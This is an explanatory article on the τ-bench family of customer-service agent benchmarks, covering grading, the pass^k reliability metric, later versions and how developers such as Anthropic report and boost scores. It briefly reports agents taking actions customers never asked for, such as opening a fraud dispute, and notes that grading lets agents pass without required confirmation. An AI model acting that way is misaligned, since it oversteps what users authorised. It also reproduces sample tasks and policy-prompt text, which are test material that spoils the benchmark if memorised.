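# How AI developers report τ-bench and similar agent benchmark scores when they launch models

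## What τ-bench measures and how a score is computed

τ-bench (read "tau-bench") is a set of test tasks for AI agents, meaning language models that can act through software tools as well as talk. Sierra, a company that builds customer-service agents, released it in June 2024. The model under test plays the service representative of an online shop or an airline. It talks with a simulated customer, reads and changes records in a mock company database, and has to keep to a written set of company rules throughout. Sierra followed it with τ²-bench in 2025 and τ³-bench in March 2026, and companies that develop language models quote scores from this family of tests when they launch a new model.

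Anthropic claimed state-of-the-art performance on τ-bench for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in its February 2025 launch post, *Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Code*. According to *Budget for Reasoning to the Token*, by the education company DeepLearning.AI, the model scored 81.2% on the retail tasks and 58.4% on the airline tasks, compared with 73.5% and 54.2% for OpenAI's o1. The model is long out of date, but it is a useful example because Anthropic later published enough detail to examine the claim closely.

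Readers who use that 58.4% score need to know what counted as a pass, how many times the agent attempted each task, which model played the customer, and whether Anthropic ran the test without changing Sierra's released version. The launch post refers readers to an appendix on scaffolding, the software that supplies a model's tools and runs its loop of actions, for part of the answer. The remaining answers depend on how the benchmark works.

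### One airline task from start to finish

Every task has a script for the customer. A second language model, the user simulator, receives the script as its instructions and writes the customer's side of the conversation. The agent never sees the script, so it can learn what the customer wants only by talking to them. In one of Sierra's sample airline tasks, the customer, whose user name is mia_li_2017, wants to change her most recent reservation to fly to San Francisco instead of Los Angeles on the same day. If the airline will not change it, she wants the agent to cancel and rebook. The script also tells the simulator to be concise.

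The agent receives the agent policy, a set of company rules, as its system prompt (the standing instructions a model reads before a conversation begins). Three lines of the policy matter for this task: the current time is 15:00 on 15 May 2024, basic economy tickets cannot be changed, and a customer cannot cancel a basic economy ticket more than 24 hours after booking it. The agent also has tools, which are functions it calls by name, such as `get_user_details`, `cancel_reservation` and `book_reservation`. Six of the airline tools read the database and six write to it. The database contains invented records for 500 users, 300 flights and 2,000 reservations.

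A correct run goes roughly as follows. The agent asks for the user name, looks up the customer's profile and goes through her reservations to find the latest. It is a basic economy ticket, booked at 18:00 on 14 May, and the fare class rules out the change she asked for. The agent tells her this, works out that only 21 hours have passed since the booking, and offers to cancel the ticket and book a new flight. The simulated customer accepts, because the script allows for it. The agent cancels the ticket and books the San Francisco flight, and the conversation ends when the simulator signals that the customer is done.

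The benchmark software then compares the final database with an annotated goal state, which is the database as it would be after exactly the changes that Sierra's annotators listed for the task. If the customer needs a particular piece of information, such as a refund total, the software also checks that the agent's messages contain it. If anything doesn't match, the agent gets no credit for the task.

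Grading this way is repeatable and takes little labor, since nobody has to read a transcript and judge it. A pass depends on the final state of the database. An agent fails if it gives in and modifies the basic economy ticket, if it refuses everything and leaves the customer with her Los Angeles flight, or if it rebooks her correctly but charges the wrong card. Its tone, its speed and the steps it takes don't affect the result. The airline policy requires the customer's explicit confirmation before any change to a booking, but an agent that makes the right change without asking still passes, because the database ends up the same. On tasks where the policy rules out everything the customer wants, the goal state is the unchanged database, so an agent can pass either by understanding the rules or by doing nothing.

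The comparison works only if each script leads to a single right outcome. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025), the paper on the benchmark's second version, describes how the original tasks depend on carefully worded customer instructions to ensure this. When the wording or the annotation is wrong, a correct agent fails. The *Benchmark* page for the original airline set on Princeton University's Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), which runs agents independently of their developers, reports known faults of this sort in 24 of the 50 tasks.

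Sierra also limited the length of a conversation, by default to 30 steps in 2024. A step is one completion by the agent's model, either a tool call or a message to the customer. An agent that has not finished by then fails the task. The rebooking above needs perhaps ten steps, or more if the customer has many reservations to search through, so the limit mostly affects agents that take unnecessary steps or use separate steps for reasoning.

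### From single trials to pass^k

Two trials of the same task rarely run alike. The agent's model may phrase a question differently or check things in another order, and the simulator may reveal the customer's wishes earlier or later, so an agent can pass a task once and fail it the next time. This inconsistency matters to a company that uses an agent to serve customers, because thousands of people will bring it nearly the same request.

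Sierra therefore reports two quantities. The first, pass^1, is the ordinary success rate, meaning the chance that one trial of a task succeeds, averaged over all tasks. The Claude 3.7 Sonnet figures are pass^1 scores. The second, pass^k, is the chance that k independent trials of the same task all succeed, averaged over all tasks. In an engineering post on how it ran the benchmark, Anthropic contrasts pass^k with pass@k, a common measure in programming tests that counts a task as solved if at least one of k attempts works. Increasing k can raise pass@k but never lower it, and the reverse is true of pass^k.

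To estimate pass^k, the tester runs each task n times, with n at least as large as k, and counts the successes c. The estimate for that task is

C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items out of a. The benchmark score is the average of this fraction over all tasks. The reasoning behind it is simple enough: of all the ways to pick k trials from the n on record, the fraction gives the share in which every trial picked was a success.

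If an agent passes a task in 6 of 8 trials, the estimate at k = 1 is 6/8. At k = 2, 15 of the 28 possible pairs of trials contain two successes, so the estimate is 15/28. At k = 4, 15 of the 70 possible sets of four trials contain only successes, so the estimate is 15/70.

| k | Sets of k trials | Sets with successes only | pass^k | pass@k, for comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 6 | 0.750 | 0.750 |
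| 2 | 28 | 15 | 0.536 | 0.964 |
| 4 | 70 | 15 | 0.214 | 1.000 |

The counting formula is unbiased. The quicker method, raising the success rate to the power k, gives too high a value on average when n is small, because a lucky run of trials raises the result by more than an unlucky run lowers it. In this example, that method gives 0.75 to the fourth power, or 0.316, well above 0.214.

Two agents with the same pass^1 can have very different pass^4 scores, because pass^k is calculated for each task and then averaged. Suppose one agent always passes three quarters of the tasks and always fails the rest, while another has a 75% chance of passing any task on each attempt. Both have a pass^1 of 75%, but the first agent's pass^4 is also 75%, while the second's is about 32%. A launch table that reports only pass^1 would show them as equal. The first agent's failures are predictable, so an operator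 could route those requests to a person, but the second agent may fail on any request.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet fell somewhere between. For the airline set-up that produced the 58.4%, Anthropic published pass^k up to k = 5, and the values run 58.4%, 44.4%, 38.4%, 35.6% and 34.0%. (The running text of the same post puts pass^1 for this set-up at 57.0%.) A single run over 50 tasks can only produce an even percentage, so 58.4% must be an average over several runs. If Anthropic ran five trials per task, the five values can be solved backwards, and they come out as whole numbers of tasks:

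| Trials passed, out of 5 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline tasks, out of 50 | 17 | 4 | 6 | 10 | 7 | 6 |

On this reading, the agent was fully reliable on 17 tasks, consistently failed 6, and had mixed results on the other 27. The headline score of 58.4% does not show this split.

Sierra's first results, from June 2024, showed the same pattern with lower scores. The strongest agent it tested, built on OpenAI's GPT-4o, had a pass^1 of about 61% in retail and 35% in airline, and a pass^8 of about 25% in retail. If the agent had an independent 61% chance of success on every attempt at every retail task, it would succeed eight times in a row only about 2% of the time, so much of the 61% came from tasks it handled almost every time. Still, on roughly three in four retail tasks, it could not be relied on to succeed eight times in a row.

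### What τ²-bench changed

In the retail and airline tasks, the customer can only talk. In real support calls, the customer often has to act as well. Sierra's post announcing the new version, *𝜏²-bench*, gives the example of a technician who can reset a setting in the company's systems but needs the customer to reboot the phone. τ²-bench keeps the two older domains and adds a third, telecom, in which the simulated customer has its own tools. Sierra calls this dual control.

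Barres and colleagues formally describe it as a decentralized partially observable Markov decision process, a standard model of several parties who act on a shared situation that none of them sees in full. The state consists of the company's database and the condition of the customer's phone. The agent can query and change the database, while the customer can inspect the phone and change its settings. They take turns, and on each turn they either call one of their own tools or send the other a message. In this domain the agent has 13 tools and the customer has 30, of which 15 read the phone's status and 15 change it.

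A generator produces the telecom tasks, whereas a person had to write each retail and airline script. The generator combines small building blocks, each made of three kinds of function. The first kind creates a fault, such as switching airplane mode on, and the second repairs it, such as switching airplane mode off. The third, called an assertion, tests a condition that must hold at the end, such as the phone's service status being "connected". After the generator combines several blocks into a task, the software checks that the assertions hold once all the repairs are made and not before. This produces 2,285 telecom tasks, from which the researchers drew a balanced sample of 114. The sampled tasks combine two to nine faults each and cover three complaints: no service, no mobile data, and no picture messages.

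τ²-bench grades telecom tasks only on the assertions. The software checks whether the phone works at the end and does not compare the company's database with an annotated copy. An agent can therefore pass by a route nobody foresaw, which removes one source of unfair failures in the older domains. However, it can also pass after making a needless change to the customer's account if no assertion covers that change. τ²-bench keeps the original checks for retail and airline, so a retail pass and a telecom pass mean slightly different things, even within one version of the benchmark.

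The tools also hold the simulator to the facts. In retail and airline it has only its script to go by, and it can forget a condition or ask for something the script rules out. In telecom it reads the phone's status from the mock device and reports what it finds, so it has less room to invent. To see whether this helped, Barres and colleagues had two annotators review each of 200 conversations in which GPT-4.1 played both sides:

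| Domain | Conversations | With any simulator error | With an error that blocks the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 100 | 47% | 13% |
| Retail | 50 | 40% | 12% |
| Telecom | 50 | 16% | 6% |

The drop in overall errors is large enough to trust. The evidence is weaker for errors that make a task impossible, since 6% and 12% of 50 conversations are only three and six cases. The airline row still matters because, if the simulator makes the task impossible in 13% of conversations, even a perfect agent would average about 87% in that set-up. Differences between strong agents near that level would then partly reflect how many of these simulator errors each agent happened to get.

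The first results on telecom were poor. With GPT-4.1 as the simulator and four trials per task, a GPT-4.1 agent scored 74% in retail, 56% in airline and 34% in telecom. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 49% in telecom and about the same in airline, where its launch coverage had given a figure about nine points higher. OpenAI's o4-mini scored 42% in telecom. Scores fell towards zero on tasks that needed more than seven actions.

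The researchers then tried to separate the difficulty of diagnosing the fault from the difficulty of talking a customer through the repair. They removed the conversation and gave the agent a written summary of the problem and every tool, including the customer's. In this solo mode, GPT-4.1 scored 18 points higher and o4-mini scored 25 points higher, so a good share of the telecom failures came from guiding the customer. Long repairs remained hard even without a customer.

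Two smaller findings in the same paper show that scores also depend on how the policy and the simulated customers are written, details that no launch table would mention. The researchers wrote an alternative telecom policy with a more detailed repair workflow, and in the ordinary mode both GPT-4.1 and o4-mini did slightly better with it. They also gave some simulated customers a personality, either a fairly competent office administrator or a retired librarian who is anxious about technology. Agents did better with the administrator than with the librarian. With customers who had no personality description, they did no better than with the librarian, and sometimes worse.

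### What τ³-bench added

Sierra's *𝜏³-Bench* adds a banking domain in which the agent has to find the relevant rules, and sometimes the names of its tools, in a collection of 698 documents. The tester can let the agent search the collection by keyword, by similarity of meaning or through a command line, or can put large parts of it in the prompt, and this choice affects the score. The best model at release passed about a quarter of the banking tasks. The release also corrects existing retail, airline and telecom tasks and adds live voice versions of the tests, with accents, noise and interruptions.

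| | τ-bench | τ²-bench | τ³-bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released | June 2024 | June 2025 | March 2026 |
| Domains | Retail (115 tasks), airline (50) | The same two, plus telecom (114) | The same three, plus banking; voice tests |
| Who has tools | Agent | Agent; in telecom the customer too | As in τ²-bench for the older domains |
| What decides a pass | Final database and required information | The same; in telecom, assertions about the outcome | In banking, the final database |
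| Changes to older domains | None | Audit and repair of the simulators | Task corrections |

### What a single percentage leaves out

A single τ-bench score in a launch table depends on which domains it includes and how they are weighted. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the combined retail and airline score would be 69.8% if each domain counts equally, or 74.3% if each task does, because retail has more than twice as many tasks as airline. Adding the 49% that Barres and colleagues measured in telecom would lower the equal-weight average to about 63%.

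Naming the domain helps, but Sierra has changed the domains while keeping their names. It repaired the user simulators for τ²-bench and corrected the tasks for τ³-bench, so "retail" in a 2024 post and "retail" in a late 2026 post may refer to noticeably different tests. The model that plays the customer is also part of the test, so an unchanged agent can score higher if a developer replaces that model with a newer one that follows its script more faithfully.

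A single run gives only a rough measurement, especially in airline, where each task is worth two percentage points. Running the benchmark several times need not be expensive. One pass through all 279 τ²-bench tasks, with GPT-4.1 as both the agent and the simulated user, cost about $40 in 2025, though models that reason at length cost more. Princeton HAL's *TAU-bench Retail* leaderboard lists Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 72.17% (83 of 115 tasks in one run), nine points below Anthropic's launch figure. For airline, Princeton HAL's *Claude-3.7 Sonnet (February 2025)* page lists 44% with a plain tool-calling scaffold and 56% with the project's own general-purpose agent. Anthropic's airline score of 58.4% came from a run with extra prompt text on how to reason about customer requests.

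## What each developer states, and what it leaves out

Sierra opened a public leaderboard for the τ-bench family in October 2025 because it thought developers were publishing scores with too little detail for a fair comparison. In the announcement, *𝜏-Bench leaderboard*, Sierra wrote that developers rarely share their prompts, experimental set-ups, inference settings (such as how long a model may reason) or compute budgets. Anthropic, OpenAI and Alibaba's Qwen team had all cited the benchmark in model releases by then. Sierra's requirements for a leaderboard entry are a reasonable standard for judging launch material because they cover most of what a reader would need to repeat the test.

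### What the leaderboard asks for

A leaderboard entry links to detailed experiment data, a public code repository and the trajectories, the full recordings of the agent's conversations with the simulated customers. Sierra marks an entry as verified if it includes the trajectories, and describes this as independent validation of the reported result. Outside researchers can also submit entries, so a model's score may not come from its developer.

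With the trajectories, an outsider can count the trials, check that the tester ran every task, look for errors by the user simulator and grade the conversations again. The trajectories also help explain a score. Sierra used them to compare two OpenAI models in *𝜏-knowledge*, a 2026 post on the banking tasks of τ³-bench. GPT-5.5 passed more tasks than GPT-5.2, even though it searched the document collection about 9 times per task and GPT-5.2 searched about 19 times. Sierra also found that many models carried out the correct actions and then did something the customer had not asked for, such as opening a fraud dispute in addition to replacing a card. A percentage doesn't show whether an agent failed in that way or never found the right rule. However, trajectories don't show how many prompts a developer tried before choosing one.

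Most launch posts come without trajectories, so readers have to rely more on the written description. Steel.dev, a website that collects benchmark results, warns readers of its τ-bench list that the prompt, tool schema (the formal description of the tools that the model receives), user simulator and number of trials can all change pass^k.

The official τ²-bench leaderboard typically uses the GPT-4.1 model dated 14 April 2025 as its simulator, according to the documentation of EvalScope, a toolkit for running benchmarks. The documentation advises testers to choose the same model if they want comparable results. A developer still has to name its simulator, because some results may not use this one.

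A developer could easily state the benchmark version by giving a release number in a footnote, so readers would know which set of retail or airline tasks the agent faced. EvalScope installs τ²-bench from release 0.2.0 of Sierra's code and identifies τ³-bench as release 1.0.0 of the same family, with more than 75 task corrections.

Developers reporting banking scores also need to state how the agent searched the documents. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, has its own implementation of these tasks, which uses a plain keyword search by default. Sierra gave the models in its later comparison a ranked keyword search, a search by meaning and a command line, and let each model decide how to use them. Two banking scores from τ³-bench could therefore come from agents with quite different search tools.

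At the release of τ³-bench, the best result on the banking tasks was about 25%, but it rose to about 40% when Sierra supplied exactly the documents each task required. A developer that quoted the higher figure without describing this set-up would appear to have made a big advance.

### Two Anthropic launches against the yardstick

Anthropic has reported τ-bench scores since autumn 2024, but how much it discloses about them can vary considerably between documents. Two examples are the *Model Card Addendum* of October 2024, which covers the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku, and *Introducing Claude 4*, the May 2025 launch post for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.

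| | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (upgraded) | Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Date | October 2024 | May 2025 |
| Where the details sit | τ-bench section of the model card | Appendix of the launch post |
| Version and domains | τ-bench, retail and airline | τ-bench, retail and airline |
| Score | 69.2% retail, 46.0% airline | Not given in the running text or appendix |
| Number of trials | Not stated, but at least eight | Not stated |
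| Reliability over repeated trials | pass^k up to k = 8, plotted for retail | Not stated |
| User simulator | Not stated | Not stated |
| Changes to the agent policy | Not stated | Prompt addendum in both domains |
| Step limit | Not stated | Raised from 30 to 100 |
| Thinking budget | Not stated | Up to 64,000 tokens |

In its 2024 document, Anthropic reported how well the agent performed over repeated trials but didn't explain how it ran the test. It described its changes to the test in the 2025 document but left out the repeated trials. Anthropic didn't name the model that played the customer in either document.

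Anthropic very likely ran eight trials per task in 2024, judging by the airline scores it lists for five Claude models: 46.0%, 36.0%, 34.5%, 22.8% and 16.0%. Eight trials on each of the 50 tasks would make 400 conversations, and the scores would correspond to 184, 144, 138, 91 and 64 successes. Nine or ten trials per task could not have produced all five scores. Eight is also the smallest number of trials that allows an estimate of pass^8.

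Anthropic also described the upgraded model as state of the art in both domains for every k from 1 to 8. This claim is harder to check than the scores, because Anthropic's table of pass^1 scores includes only Claude models and its pass^k chart covers only retail. Anthropic explains in a footnote that it left OpenAI's o1 models out of its evaluation tables because they use much more computation before answering.

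The leaderboard in Sierra's original code repository fills part of the gap. It gives airline results for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and for GPT-4o, both with plain tool calling:

| Model | pass^1 | pass^2 | pass^3 | pass^4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (upgraded) | 46.0% | 32.6% | 26.3% | 22.5% |
| GPT-4o | 42.0% | 27.3% | 22.0% | 20.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | 36.0% | 22.4% | 16.9% | |

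These figures support the claim in the comparison with GPT-4o up to k = 4, where the lead is 2.5 points, or little more than one task in 50. The size of the lead also depends on which GPT-4o score is used. In Sierra's first results, from June 2024, GPT-4o scored about 35% in the airline domain, seven points lower than on this leaderboard. Against that older score, the lead at pass^1 would be eleven points rather than the four in the repository.

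In its text, Anthropic compared Claude 3.5 Haiku with a different model in each domain. It wrote that the new model outperformed the older and larger Claude 3 Opus in retail, with 51.0% against 45.1%, and outperformed Claude 3 Haiku in airline, with 22.8% against 16.0%. Claude 3 Opus scored 34.5% in airline, almost twelve points above the new model. Anthropic included that score in its table, but a reader of the text alone would probably conclude that the small model had overtaken the large one in customer service generally.

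### What the Claude 4 chart cannot tell a reader

Anthropic's launch post for the Claude 4 models gives their coding scores in the body but covers τ-bench only in the benchmark graphics and the appendix. Someone who looks only at the graphics misses the prompt addendum and the higher step limit. They may also miss that the post reports each model's highest score, with or without extended thinking (a mode in which the model reasons at length before it answers).

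For other tests, the appendix includes scores without extended thinking, so readers can judge how much it affects the results. Without extended thinking, Opus 4 scores 33.9% on AIME, a mathematics competition, and 74.9% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Anthropic also reports such scores for two more benchmarks that it ran with extended thinking. τ-bench is the only benchmark in that group for which it doesn't.

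Anthropic's Claude 4 post doesn't give a τ-bench result with the default configuration, even in its appendix. Anthropic had handled this better in its October 2024 model card, which gave two results for Claude 3.5 Sonnet on OSWorld, a test in which a model operates a computer from screenshots. The model completed 14.9% of the tasks within the standard 15 steps (95% confidence interval 11.3% to 18.5%), and 22% after Anthropic optimized the prompt and allowed up to 50 steps (95% confidence interval 17.8% to 26.2%). Readers can't separate the effect of the prompt from the effect of the extra steps, but they can see the combined effect and that the intervals overlap slightly.

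Anthropic also doesn't explain how the competitors' τ-bench scores were obtained, including whether those models ran with their own prompt additions, or with the same step limit and simulated customer as its own models. It does explain a difference in the scores for SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repairs, where its own figures cover all 500 problems and OpenAI's cover a subset of 477.

### How the details move between documents

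A reader following one developer over time has to look in a different place at almost every launch. In October 2024, Anthropic put the τ-bench scores in the body of the announcement, alongside the previous model's, and the reliability data in the model card. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in February 2025, the announcement referred readers to an appendix on scaffolding, and the pass^k values up to k = 5 came later in a separate engineering post. For Claude 4, the method was again in an appendix.

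The role of system cards has also changed. Anthropic's *System Card Addendum* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.1, published that August, opens with chapters on safeguards, agentic safety, alignment, model welfare and reward hacking (when a model exploits flaws in a task to earn credit). By September 2026, system cards also included general capability results. The "Benchmarked Capabilities" entry for Claude Sonnet 5.5 on Anthropic's Transparency Hub, a set of summary pages about its models, contains no scores and refers readers to Section 8 of the system card. Readers who want to rely on a score for a recent Claude model therefore need to check the capabilities section of its system card as well as the announcement and summary page.

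### What survives in lists of scores

Many readers get scores from websites that collect them instead of from the launch material. These sites are useful for seeing which developers report the benchmark and on which domains, but less so for judging a score, because they usually leave out the test conditions.

LLM Stats' *Tau2 Telecom* page listed 30 models in May 2026. All the scores were self-reported, and the site had verified none of them. LLM Stats has separate pages for the other two domains, *Tau2 Retail* with 23 models and *Tau2 Airline* with 20. Another site, Codesota, gives one combined τ²-bench score per model and labels the leading entries "unverified".

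| Developer | Model | Domain | Score | Listed by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.6 | Telecom | 99.3% | LLM Stats |
| Meituan | LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601 | Telecom | 99.3% | LLM Stats |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.4 | Telecom | 98.9% | LLM Stats |
| Meituan | LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601 | Airline | 76.5% | LLM Stats |
| Meituan | LongCat-Flash-Thinking | Airline | 67.5% | LLM Stats |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.1 | Airline | 67.0% | LLM Stats |
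| Z.ai | GLM-5 | Combined | 89.7% | Codesota |
| StepFun | Step-3.5-Flash | Combined | 88.2% | Codesota |
| Alibaba | Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | Combined | 86.7% | Codesota |
| Alibaba | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | Combined | 81.2% | Codesota |

At least ten of the 30 models with a telecom score on LLM Stats have no airline score there, and at least seven have no retail score. Some developers have given reasons for leaving out airline, mostly to do with faulty tasks. Whatever the reason, readers see more scores from telecom, where the highest scores are.

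Claude Opus 4.6 leads in telecom, and Anthropic's models hold four of the top five places on the LLM Stats retail page, but no Claude model is in the top three in the airline domain. The list includes only models with reported scores, so this doesn't show that Claude models are weak in that domain.

The order at the top of the telecom page means very little. GPT-5.4 is 0.4 points behind Claude Opus 4.6, a gap of less than half of one task out of 114. A different simulator or a few more trials could easily reverse their order.

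Combined scores are also hard to interpret unless the reader knows which domains went into them. Codesota describes the benchmark as covering retail and airline and the score as an average across domains, which is hard to reconcile with GLM-5's 89.7%. If the model had equaled the best airline score on LLM Stats, 76.5%, it would have needed an impossible 102.9% in retail to reach that average. With the same airline score, an average over all three domains is possible, but retail and telecom would have to average about 96%. Z.ai may also have used a corrected set of airline tasks, which would make a higher airline score plausible. Codesota's description fits neither explanation, so the figure is of little use without Z.ai's own documentation.

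Published airline scores may come from different versions of the benchmark. Sierra wrote in 2026 that leading models routinely exceed 80% on the older domains, including airline, but no model on the LLM Stats airline page reaches 80%. The task corrections in τ³-bench probably account for part of the difference, though Sierra may also have been describing newer models.

Sites that list scores sometimes disagree about which benchmark a score comes from. Steel.dev lists Step-3.5-Flash's 88.2% as a τ-bench score, while Codesota lists it under τ²-bench. The τ-bench label would place the model alongside 2024 results from a test that had no telecom domain and used an older user simulator. StepFun's own document is the place to check which label is correct. Both sites link to documents for the models they list, and these are worth reading before quoting any score.

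### Who runs τ³-bench

The most detailed comparison on τ³-bench, the newest part of the τ-bench family, comes from Sierra itself. After the benchmark's release in March 2026, Sierra evaluated 11 variants of leading models on the banking tasks, all at their maximum reasoning effort and with the same search tools, and published both pass^1 and pass^4. These shared settings remove most of the set-up differences that make launch scores hard to compare.

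| | GPT-5.2, high reasoning | GPT-5.5, extra-high reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| When Sierra reported it | At release, March 2026 | Later in 2026 |
| pass^1 | 25.5% | 37.4% |
| pass^4 | 9.3% | 20.6% |

If Sierra ran four trials of each of the 97 banking tasks, as the published values suggest, GPT-5.2 passed 9 tasks in all four trials and GPT-5.5 passed 20. Sierra describes the rise of 11.9 points in pass^1 as progress at the frontier. Most of it may well be, but some could come from the test conditions, because the two models ran at different levels of reasoning effort and the common search set-up belongs to the later evaluation.

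Sierra has invited developers to run the banking tasks on their own models and treat the result as a measure of work that depends on company documents. Developers have an obvious reason to hesitate, because a banking score of 37.4% looks poor in a launch chart beside a telecom score of 98.9%, even though it leaves far more room to tell good agents apart. A developer that reports only the older domains is reporting the tasks on which most leading models already score highly.

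Sierra also supplies the comparison across companies for the voice tests. It reports that the best voice score rose from 30% for OpenAI's gpt-realtime-1.0, released in August 2025, to 67% for xAI's grok-voice-think-fast-1.0 in April 2026. For reference, it puts the best text models (Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5) at about 85% and GPT-4.1 at 54%.

A voice score needs a description of the audio conditions, just as a banking score needs a description of the search tools. When Sierra released τ³-bench, the voice agents it tested scored 31% to 51% with clean audio and 26% to 38% under realistic conditions. Sierra says the latest jump, to xAI's 67%, was 29 points, so the previous best was 38%. That matches the top of the realistic range, so xAI's score was most likely also measured under realistic conditions. If so, a developer that compared its own clean-audio score with xAI's 67%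 would be using a score from an easier test.

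## Changes to the prompts: what is added and how much it raises the score

A developer can raise a τ-bench score without changing the model by adding text to the agent policy or to the user simulator's instructions. In the best-documented case, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's airline score rose from 40.4% to 58.4% when Anthropic added a short block of text to the policy. How impressive such a rise is depends on what the added text does.

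Some addenda give general advice about reasoning, such as telling the agent to write down its thoughts before it acts or to check a tool's output before it replies. This advice is not specific to airlines or phones, so a company could add it to its own rules and a rival developer could add it to the benchmark's. The gain therefore probably carries over to other work, and the score describes the model as used with this advice.

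Other addenda correct mistakes the developer has seen a model make in one domain. To write one, someone has to run the test, read the failed conversations and work out where the agent went wrong. If the agent keeps charging silver members for a second bag, a line about silver members' bags will probably stop it. The score goes up, but part of the gain comes from the work of the person who wrote the line, and the agent may be no better at following an unfamiliar policy.

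Adding text to the simulated customer's prompt changes the test rather than the agent. It can fix a real fault, such as a customer who ends the conversation too early, but it can also make the customer more patient or helpful than Sierra intended. Any agent would do better with an easier customer, so a score from the altered test isn't comparable with scores from the original.

Anthropic's 2025 launches include examples of all of these. The company published the wording of only one prompt addendum, which mixes general advice with details of the airline's rules.

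### Claude 3.7 Sonnet and a tool that does nothing

The technology site Notebookcheck reprinted the appendix to the Claude 3.7 Sonnet launch post in *Anthropic launches smarter Claude 3.7 Sonnet AI that can play Pokémon Red* (2025). According to the appendix, Anthropic added text to the airline policy instructing Claude to make better use of a "planning" tool, where the model writes down its thoughts as it works through a conversation. Anthropic also raised the step limit to allow for the extra steps. The news site Data Phoenix links both the retail and airline launch scores to this tool.

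Anthropic described the "think" tool in an engineering post in March 2025, and the software developer Simon Willison explained how it works on his blog (Willison (2025), in *The "think" tool*). Calling the tool only keeps the model's text in the conversation, where the model can read it again later, whereas an ordinary tool call has outside software do something, such as look up a reservation, and return the result. Willison expected models from other companies to benefit from the same technique.

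The launch appendix mentions only the tool and the habit of writing thoughts down, so a reader would reasonably take the airline addendum for general advice. The engineering post gives more detail, including an example of the prompt and an ablation, which is an experiment that compares a full set-up with versions that lack one or more of its parts.

### How much the tool and the text each contributed

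Anthropic's *The "think" tool* reports four configurations of Claude 3.7 Sonnet on the airline tasks:

| Airline configuration | pass^1 | pass^2 | pass^3 | pass^4 | pass^5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline, with neither the tool nor extended thinking | 33.2% | 20.6% | 14.8% | 11.6% | 10.0% |
| "Think" tool alone | 40.4% | 25.4% | 18.6% | 14.0% | 10.0% |
| Extended thinking alone | 41.2% | 29.0% | 23.2% | 19.2% | 16.0% |
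| "Think" tool with optimized prompt | 58.4% | 44.4% | 38.4% | 35.6% | 34.0% |

The bottom row matches the launch score exactly, so the launch run almost certainly used this set-up. Its score is 25.2 points above the baseline. The tool alone added 7.2 points, and the prompt text added the other 18.0.

The difference is larger still for reliability. If Anthropic ran five trials per task, the rows work out to these numbers of tasks:

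| Airline configuration | Passed all five trials | Mixed results | Failed all five trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 5 tasks | 25 | 20 |
| "Think" tool alone | 5 | 32 | 13 |
| Extended thinking alone | 8 | 26 | 16 |
| "Think" tool with optimized prompt | 17 | 27 | 6 |

With the tool alone, the agent occasionally passed some tasks that it had always failed before, but it still passed only five every time. With the added text, that number more than tripled. This is consistent with the text supplying checks that the agent otherwise remembered only some of the time, although the experiment can't prove that explanation.

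The text of the same post gives different figures from the table for two of these rows. It puts the baseline at 37.0% instead of 33.2%, and the prompted set-up at 57.0% instead of 58.4%. The gain is then 20.0 points, which Anthropic describes as a 54% relative improvement. The relative improvement calculated from the table is 76%. The figures in the text probably come from a separate set of runs, because in five trials of 50 tasks they would require 92.5 and 142.5 successes, which are not whole numbers.

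The two baselines could easily differ by 3.8 points through chance alone. The standard error of each airline row, which measures how far chance typically moves a result, is about two points if the 50 tasks are treated as fixed. The 18-point gain from the prompt text is about five times its standard error, so chance is a poor explanation for it. The tool and the text together probably added between 20 and 25 points.

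The second row of the table may be closer to τ-bench's default score than the first row, the "baseline". Anthropic describes the "think" tool as part of the benchmark's standard environment, and if that is right, anyone who runs the benchmark as Sierra ships it gets the tool too. The 44% that Princeton HAL measured with a plain tool-calling scaffold is also closer to the second row. Compared with a default that includes the tool, Anthropic added the prompt text and raised the step limit.

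The retail scores differ much less. Claude scored 78.3% at baseline, 77.0% with extended thinking and 81.2% with the "think" tool, which again matches the launch figure. At pass^5, the three scores were 58.3%, 54.8% and 62.6%. Anthropic reports no retail run with an optimized prompt. The tool's gain over the baseline is about three points, or 17 more successes in 575 conversations. That is less than twice the standard error of the difference, so the gain could be a small real effect or mostly luck.

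Claude 3.7 Sonnet's retail score at launch comes from a run without any added policy text, and it would have been nearly as high without the tool. Most of the airline score's lead over the baseline came from the addendum. Anthropic says the airline policy is harder to follow than the retail one, so examples of how to reason about it helped more. That is plausible, and it fits the tool's modest effect in programming, where Anthropic found that adding it improved SWE-bench results by 1.6% on average.

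### What the airline text contained

The example prompt that Anthropic published opens with general advice. Before acting or replying after a tool result, the agent should use the tool to:

- list the rules that apply to the request
- check that it has all the information it needs
- verify that the planned action complies with the policies
- go over the tool results for correctness

A developer could add these lines to any policy without knowing anything about the business.

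Two worked examples for this airline follow. In the first, a customer wants to cancel a flight. The notes say to check whether the booking is less than 24 hours old and, if it isn't, to check the ticket class and insurance. They also say to confirm that the customer hasn't flown any part of the trip. In the second, a customer wants three tickets to New York with two checked bags each. The notes give the baggage fee for each membership level, which is $150 for a regular member, who gets one free bag per passenger, and nothing for a silver or gold member. They also list the payment rules. The customer can use at most one travel certificate, one credit card and three gift cards, all of which must already be in their profile, and any money left over on a travel certificate is lost.

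The 24-hour check decides the sample task about mia_li_2017, whose ticket was 21 hours old. Anthropic's text includes a reminder to make that check whenever someone wants to cancel. Without the reminder, the agent has to find the rule in a long policy on its own, which is a large part of what τ-bench was designed to test.

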